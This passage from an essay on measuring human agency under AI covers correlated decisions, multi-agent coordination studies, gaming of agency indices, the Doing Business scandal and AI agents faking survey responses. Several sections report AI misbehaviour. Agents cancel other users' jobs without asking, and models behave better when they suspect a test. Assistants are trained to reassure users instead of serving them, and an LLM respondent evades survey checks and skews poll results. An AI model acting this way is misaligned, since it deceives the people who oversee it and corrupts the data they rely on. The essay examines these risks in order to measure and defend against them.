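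Weighting decisions by the money involved would give an investor's $200,000 trade a thousand times the weight of a $200 benefit payment that determines whether a family eats. Respondents could instead rate how much a bad decision would have mattered to them, as in the draft survey module on AI. These ratings would still miss choices that matter little to each person but a great deal to everyone together. For example, an app's choice of top headline makes little difference to one reader, but could affect an election if ten million readers see it.

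### When everyone does well and the group does badly

Pro-WEAI is meant to capture collective agency by asking individuals whether they belong to a group. A woman who is active in a savings club can count as adequate even if its members have never changed anything outside it. The researchers dropped a pilot indicator for membership of an influential group because it was too closely tied to the membership question. Malapit and colleagues tried asking whether respondents had an effective voice in their groups, but too few respondents belonged to a group.

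Better questions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because what a group can do depends on how its members' choices relate to one another. Suppose that each member of the housing panel, working alone, judges 80% of applications correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of the five is then right 94% of the time, because the others usually outvote a member who gets it wrong. Now suppose they all adopt an AI system that is right 90% of the time. Every member has become more accurate and may be delighted, but the panel now gets only 90% right, because all five make the same mistakes. (People who read the same files never make entirely unrelated mistakes, so 94% is a best case.)

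An experiment with AI agents shows the same effect when the difficulty is allocation. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents chose one of two services or waited. The group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. The agents received either one number for the whole group or a different number each. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

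In an extreme case, all nine agents always make the same choice, and they choose the larger service two thirds of the time. They complete six jobs when they choose the larger service and two when they choose the smaller one, for an average of 4.7. If six agents always choose the larger service and three always choose the smaller one, they complete all eight jobs. Two thirds of the choices go to the larger service in both cases, so a record of individual choices would look the same.

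A population survey could capture some of this by reporting how alike people's choices are. If n people's choices have an average correlation of r, they contain as much independent variation as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people choosing separately. A thousand people with an average correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 91 independent people. If they all start using the same assistant and the correlation rises to 0.1, they are equivalent to about 10. This matters for collective agency because a town that has made a mistake relies on somebody having wanted, or tried, something different. But people also choose alike because they want the same things, and a town that agrees on clean water hasn't lost any agency. Randomising what the assistant recommends, as in the experiment with the fifty analysts, would help to separate the two.

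Giving everyone a different assistant doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared groups in which each user had a personal agent with groups in which one coordinator agent served everyone. They ran 77 scenarios in which the users' requests competed for something scarce but left room for compromise. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the personal agents could send one another messages or comments.

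| Shared resource | Measure of success | Personal agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of completed jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of added code, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Full calendar at a clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

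In another set of scenarios, people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the personal agents did. This is because when a team placed an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent placing it in 94% to 99% of cases, but that agent had the message in front of it at the time in only 47% to 67%. A survey asking users whether their agent had passed on their request could miss this problem, since nearly all of them could have answered yes.

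Agents also did less as groups grew. For one OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. Some models' agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, though this often raised the group's total.

These results come from simulated users in situations designed to cause conflict, so they show that personal agents can make a group worse off, but not how often they do. Stricter instructions can also fix the problem in some cases. When the clinic's personal agents were given stricter rules about booking and sharing information, they succeeded 95% of the time and outperformed the coordinator. The study compares only different ways of using AI, so it doesn't show whether the users would have done better by talking among themselves.

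Better outcomes also don't necessarily mean more agency. The coordinator does well because it decides for everybody, which makes it a decisive coalition of one. This is sensible delegation if the users can dismiss it. Otherwise, they get better dinners but have less control, and an index based on outcomes would miss the loss of control.

One remedy is to apply Alkire and Foster's method to groups instead of people. Researchers could check every housing panel in a country on five points: whether the panel as a whole rejects most planted errors, whether it could work without AI within three months, whether people still write the files, whether members see options the AI left out, and whether applicants can get bad decisions changed. H would be the share of panels that fail at least two checks, ideally weighted by the number of applicants they serve. The panel in the running example would fail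 the check on planted errors by its third year, and by its fifth it would also fail the checks on working without AI and writing the files.

The test has to cover the right group, though. Every firm in an industry might pass individually even if competition kept the industry as a whole from returning decisions to people.

### One number or several

A dashboard presents indicators side by side without combining them. Alkire and colleagues argue for a single index instead, partly because governments tended to overlook empowerment when it was hard to quantify. Anyone can use a single number to see whether women's empowerment has risen since 2012 and where it is lowest. An index built with their method can also be broken down into its indicators, so readers can see which ones account for a change.

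The best argument for an index is that it can show whether losses fall on the same people. In one town of ten people, two have lost control of all five areas of life from the earlier example, and the other eight have lost control of none. In another town of ten, everyone has lost control of one area, with two people affected in each area. A dashboard would show 20% in every area for both towns. With a cutoff of 0.4, M0 is 0.2 in the first town and zero in the second. With a cutoff of 0.2, M0 is 0.2 in both, but H is 20% in the first and 100% in the second.

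To get this advantage, researchers need every indicator for every person. Seymour and colleagues found that the revised version of pro-WEAI included 767 more women than the pilot, mainly because it dropped two indicators. One of these was about respect between adults in the household, so women who were the only adult at home could not answer it. Surveys about AI would lose far more people, because many patients don't know whether providers have used AI in their care, and these patients are also the least able to object to it.

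An index also needs every component to mean the same thing in each country and year. A dashboard can drop an indicator that fails a test of measurement invariance and keep the rest. Some quantities also have no common unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that neither AI's capabilities nor society's capacity to control them has an agreed measure on a single scale, so one can be subtracted from the other only figuratively. Averaging a hospital's recovery time with its patients' sense of control would be arbitrary for the same reason.

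The case for a dashboard is strongest for collective agency, because the evidence covers different units. A survey measures individuals, a switch-off drill measures an institution, and voting records measure a committee. No person has a score on all three, so the results can't be added up person by person. A sensible compromise would be to calculate one index for individuals from a single survey and publish it with its indicators, next to separate figures for groups. Readers could then see if the index held steady while fewer institutions could work without AI. In a combined score, individuals' satisfaction could offset the institutions' loss.

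## How agency indicators could be gamed

Voters and regulators will judge ministries, companies and AI developers by measures of agency, whether researchers publish a single index or a page of separate figures. These organizations could improve their figures by giving people more control, but other ways of improving them are usually easier.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in British monetary policy tended to collapse once officials tried to use them to guide policy. A year later, the psychologist Donald Campbell went further, arguing in what is known as Campbell's law that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they distort the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Detectives could raise it by offering leniency to burglars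 who confessed to other break-ins, so a burglar who admitted to many crimes could get off more lightly than one who admitted to just one.

A simple model shows how gaming makes a score less informative:

score = real control + measurement error + gaming

Suppose real control varies between government offices with a standard deviation of 1, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Without gaming, scores have a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with real control. Then the government ties budgets to the scores, and offices inflate theirs by amounts that are unrelated to their real control and have a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation drops to 1/√3.5, or 0.53. If every office inflated its score by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 0.89 and the ranking would be as accurate as before, but anyone comparing this year's scores with last year's would wrongly conclude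 that control had increased.

### Approvals in name only

The number of decisions that people approve is the easiest figure for an institution to game. In this invented example, an AI system recommends decisions on 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 5% of them wrong. Caseworkers review a random fifth of the claims. The government then sets a target of human sign-off on 90% of decisions but gives the ministry no extra staff, so the caseworkers spread the same 4,000 hours over more claims. The catch rates come from planting known mistakes among the claims.

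| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with human sign-off | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Time per review | 12 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Planted mistakes that reviewers catch | 80% | 6% |
| Real mistakes among the reviewed claims | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Real mistakes corrected | 800 | 270 |

The ministry has met its target without lying, but it corrects about a third as many mistakes as before. The figure no longer indicates that anyone has read the claim, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The target has also changed how caseworkers do their jobs, as Campbell's law describes. They used to read claims, and now they mostly click through them.

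Multiplying the sign-off rate by the catch rate gives a better indicator, which falls from 16% to 5.4%. But the ministry could still change what counts as a decision. If it reclassified 30,000 automatic refusals for missing documents as "administrative closures", only 70,000 decisions would remain and 63,000 signatures would meet the target. Whoever sets the target should therefore define a decision from the applicant's side, as any application that the ministry answered or left unanswered past the deadline.

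An institution can just as easily add committee members who decide in name only. In its third year, the city's housing panel has five members, two of whom still read the files. If the city appointed four more people who had no time to read them, it could report nine human votes instead of five, but seven of those votes would follow the AI system.

### Choosing the wording, the sample and the weights

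Governments and firms that run their own surveys can bias an index of agency without faking any answers. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how people could bias an AI system that is supposed to follow society's values by influencing who counts as a member of society, how their values are measured, and how the system combines those values. Baum points out that each step has several ethically defensible options, so a designer can work out which one gives the preferred result and then defend it on principle. The designer of an agency index can do the same.

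A company could ask whether customers feel free to use its assistant as they like, instead of whether they could get a bad decision reversed. It could survey only current users, which leaves out everyone who quit in frustration. A government could drop respondents who don't know whether AI played a part in their case, on the plausible grounds that they can't judge it.

The choice of weights leaves the most room for gaming an agency index. Suppose satisfaction with AI services rises by 6 points, while people's ability to reverse decisions falls by 3 and institutions' ability to catch errors falls by 5. With equal weights, the index falls by 0.7 points. With a weight of 60% on satisfaction and 20% on each of the others, it rises by 2 points.

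An organisation can make agency appear to improve by choosing which version of an index to publish. If agency hasn't changed and an analyst tries 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant rise is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real versions would overlap, so the chance would be lower. The organisation can prevent this by announcing the main version before collecting the data, as long as somebody outside the organisation keeps a copy of the announcement.

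### The Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, and many governments worked hard to improve their rank. After staff reported irregularities, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

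By October 2017 the team had finished the 2018 edition and cleared it for printing, with China in 85th place, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was in sensitive negotiations to raise more capital from its members, including China. Aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had the team recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to use only the higher-scoring city, Beijing or Shanghai, but applying the same rule to other countries would have raised some of China's neighbours in the ranking.

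A small group then looked for data points that were open to reasonable question and that they could change without affecting other countries. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, and experts disagreed about the law's effect. The group changed three of these data points, which raised China's score by nearly one point, and the published report ranked China 78th.

Machen and colleagues write that Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders and by then a director at the Bank, told the team working on the 2020 edition to find a way to move Jordan off the top of the list of most improved countries. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms, and Azerbaijan dropped off the list. He told the investigators that leaving the reforms out was correct.

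Machen and colleagues concluded that the changes for China resulted from pressure by Kim's aides and by Georgieva and Djankov, who was advising her at the time. They found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reaffirmed its confidence in her. The investigators also described unwritten rules and staff who feared retaliation. The Bank sold governments advice on the reforms it was scoring, so it had an interest in seeing its clients rise in the rankings.

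The Bank had paused the report in 2020, soon after staff reported the irregularities. On 16 September 2021, after several audits and the WilmerHale investigation, the World Bank (2021) ended the report and promised a new approach to assessing business conditions.

The changes were small and defensible, which should worry anyone planning an agency index. An index that measures whether a hospital could be working without AI within three months would depend on many judgments at least as debatable as the one about Chinese loans. The ranking also gave people a reason to fight over small changes, because less than a point made a difference of seven places. Publishing scores with margins of error and without ranks would reduce the temptation to make such changes.

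### Training AI to score well

AI developers can influence the figures through their products. Suppose a company ends each conversation by asking users how much in control they felt, and trains its assistant to raise those ratings. The assistant could learn to do what people want, but it could also learn to ask permission for trivial steps, offer three options that barely differ, and end every recommendation by telling users the choice is theirs.

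Nobody at the company has to intend this, and users may not notice. More than half of the fifty analysts felt that their recommendation was mainly their own, although they had usually followed the agent. Training could strengthen that feeling without reducing the agent's influence. Users' ratings wouldn't correct the problem, because people tend to approve of conversations that could disempower them.

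A company or regulator could test whether a new version of an assistant helps users get what they want or only makes them feel more in control. It would randomly assign users to the new or old version and ask them to write down what they wanted before each task. If users of the new version felt more in control but didn't get what they had written down more often than the others, the company would have trained the assistant to reassure them.

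Tests of AI assistants can also be gamed. HumanAgencyBench scores replies to a fixed set of messages, and a developer could train on similar ones. An assistant that always asked a clarifying question would do well on one part of the benchmark but annoy users whose requests were already clear. Keeping the test messages secret stops developers from training on them, but a model might still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

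Advanced models sometimes say during a test that they suspect they are being tested. If a new model did better than an older one but also voiced this suspicion more often, testers couldn't easily tell whether it behaved better in general or only when it suspected a test.

Suspecting a test could have a large effect on a model's agency score, though it doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior. Suppose an assistant leaves important decisions to users 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of test conversations, it will score about 93%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, it will leave the decision to users in about 55% of them.

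### Changing the attitudes that surveys measure

AI systems could also raise the figures by changing what people think about control. Suppose millions of people discuss their work and money with the same few assistants, which tend to describe delegation as sensible and reversible. If this raised people's average rating of their own control by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, the rise would be about four times the sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people. It would look like a real gain in control, even though no one had answered falsely.

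Baum treats changing people's values as one way to manipulate what a society appears to want, alongside extremes such as killing or silencing people who hold rival views. He doesn't think changing values is always bad. Teaching and open argument also do it, and few people would want to stop them. He argues that telling good influence from bad requires an ethical standard from outside the society's combined values, because the influence has already changed those values. Surveys are circular in the same way, because asking people how much control they have can't settle whether an AI assistant has misled them about it.

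Anchoring vignettes would detect part of the shift. If assistants had lowered people's standard for "a lot of say", people would give higher ratings both to themselves and to fictional residents such as Lena. If assistants had instead persuaded people that their own say was greater than it was, the ratings of fictional residents would look normal. To detect this, researchers would have to compare people's answers with what happens when they try to get a decision reversed.

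### Respondents that aren't people

Some survey answers may not come from people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent to test whether standard checks would detect it. One part of the program read survey pages and entered answers, with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part was a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given an invented age, sex, income, education, home state and party, and had access to its earlier answers. A single prompt of about 500 words instructed it to answer as a person with those traits would.

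Westwood ran 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and the respondent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed to have visited the moon. It declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing computer code in Fortran. It also followed instructions to distort the results. When told to favour one American party, it favoured that party in nearly all its answers about presidential candidates, while still reporting its assigned party affiliation.

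Completing a survey cost about $0.05 and typically paid $1.50. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign.

An average score is also easy to manipulate. If 1,000 people rate their control at 6 out of 10 on average, adding 53 fake respondents who all answer 10 raises the average to 6.2, an increase of nearly three times the sampling error. At Westwood's prices, the attacker would spend less than $3 on AI and collect about $80 in rewards.

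The main objection is that passing a survey's checks is the easy part. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that panels such as Prolific follow each member's behaviour and devices over time, and that an agent would have to build up a credible history there without anyone noticing. Westwood didn't test this. To save time, he also generated most of the answers without running them through the part of the program that imitates a person at a keyboard. (One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.)

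Estimates of how many respondents are automated vary widely. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else, and most of these looked like old-fashioned bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector they used had identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and flagged none of the 124 human ones. But Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because they have no access to the detector.

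In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, a different set of tests flagged 6% to 41% of participants, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people whom researchers had verified in person. Some of those flagged may have been careless people or people using a chatbot for help, so the platform figures are probably closer to an upper limit on the share of AI agents.

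People who use chatbots for help are easier to count. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 completed studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for help in only 1% of those studies, with no sign of an increase over more than three years. Most had used it this way at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The 1% figure leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

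In the study, over half of the assisted submissions included chatbot help with subjective answers, such as attitudes and preferences, so some people let a chatbot help decide which opinions they report. About half involved ratings, multiple choice or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for chatbot help does not cover because it checks only free text. Researchers paid in all 60 cases where they had visibly banned AI and made a decision on payment.

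Dishonest humans are still the larger problem in many online polls. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 people who had signed up to take polls for rewards. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station. About 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which would badly inflate the share who feel in control. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut that 7% to 1%. Keeping only people Pew could find in a voter file raised it to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses.

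Trap questions would not catch Westwood's respondent, which denied every impossible claim. Video checks may work better for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that in *Mission Possible*, by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, but only 17% of AI agents did. Westwood, however, considers such checks easy to beat. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that three small, freely available models passed every attention check in a test survey, partly by reading labels in the page's code. They propose hiding the labels, which takes little work but won't stop an agent that can read the screen.

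### Defences and what they leave open

**Unannounced audits** work best against approvals given without real review. An outside auditor plants mistakes or switches the AI off without warning. The auditor needs staff who can write convincing mistakes and stop any that get through, and the penalty has to be large. The hypothetical ministry would need another 14,000 hours a year to review each of its 90,000 claims properly, which would cost $560,000 at $40 an hour. If it is audited one year in four, the fine would have to be $2.24 million for the expected penalty to equal what the ministry saves by skipping these reviews, and the fine would come out of the public budget. Audits with planted mistakes also don't detect the AI's influence over choices that have no wrong answer.

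**Rotating the questions** makes it harder to coach staff or train a model on a test, but it also makes results harder to compare. Suppose a survey draws five new questions a year from a large bank, and the average answers to questions in the bank differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The random choice of questions then adds an error of 0.8/√5, or 0.36 points, about five times the sampling error with 1,000 respondents. Researchers can reduce this error by testing every question beforehand and keeping some of them fixed, but anyone gaming the survey can then focus on the fixed questions. Rotation also doesn't help if a model recognises the kind of test it is taking, whatever the questions.

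**In-person samples** keep out nearly all automated respondents, because an interviewer goes to a randomly chosen address and talks to whoever lives there. This takes far more time and money than an online poll. A cheaper method is to recruit people at random offline and let them answer online. Mercer considers such panels generally immune to bogus respondents, though a genuine member could still ask a chatbot for help. With in-person surveys, interviewers sometimes make up interviews to avoid a trip, and people may give a stranger the answer that looks best. In-person surveys also don't help if AI has already changed what people think.

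**Independent statistical offices** make it harder for a government to adjust the wording, weights or release date. Machen and colleagues recommended similar protections for *Doing Business*, including written procedures, routine outside audits and access to the underlying data for other researchers. The drawbacks are mostly political, because ministers have to accept bad news on a date they didn't choose. Legal independence can also fail under pressure. Argentina's government replaced officials at its statistics institute in 2007, and for years afterwards published inflation rates far below independent estimates. In Greece, Andreas Georgiou took over the national statistics agency in 2010. The European Union's statistics office accepted his deficit figures, but Greek prosecutors pursued him for years. Even a fully independent office relies on data from hospitals and AI companies, which can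 send it misleading records.

**Pairing measures that fail in different ways** protects against more kinds of gaming than any other defence. For each figure that people have a reason to raise, researchers publish a second one that wouldn't change if someone gamed the first.

| Figure someone wants to raise | A cheap way to raise it | Figure to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off rate | Faster approvals | Share of planted mistakes that the institution corrects |
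| Users who feel in control | Reassuring language | How often users get what they wrote down beforehand |
| Assistant's score on an agency test | Training on similar messages | The same scoring applied to a random sample of real conversations |
| Managers who believe they could work without AI | Optimistic answers | Recovery time in an unannounced drill |
| Average control in an online poll | Fake respondents | The same question in a random in-person sample |

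If both figures in a pair rise, gaming is a less likely explanation, because someone would have had to game each one separately. If only one rises, there may be an innocent reason. For instance, users could feel more in control because an assistant explains its work better. Each gap therefore needs investigating, which adds to the cost of collecting everything twice. The sample of real conversations also requires access to private chats.

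The weakest pairs of indicators are those made up of two survey questions, because a widely used AI assistant could shift the answers to both. An institution can also publish the more flattering figure of a pair on its front page and put the other in an appendix. To prevent this, a regulator could require a ministry to state its sign-off rate and its catch rate in the same sentence, such as "Caseworkers approved 90% of decisions and caught 6% of planted mistakes."
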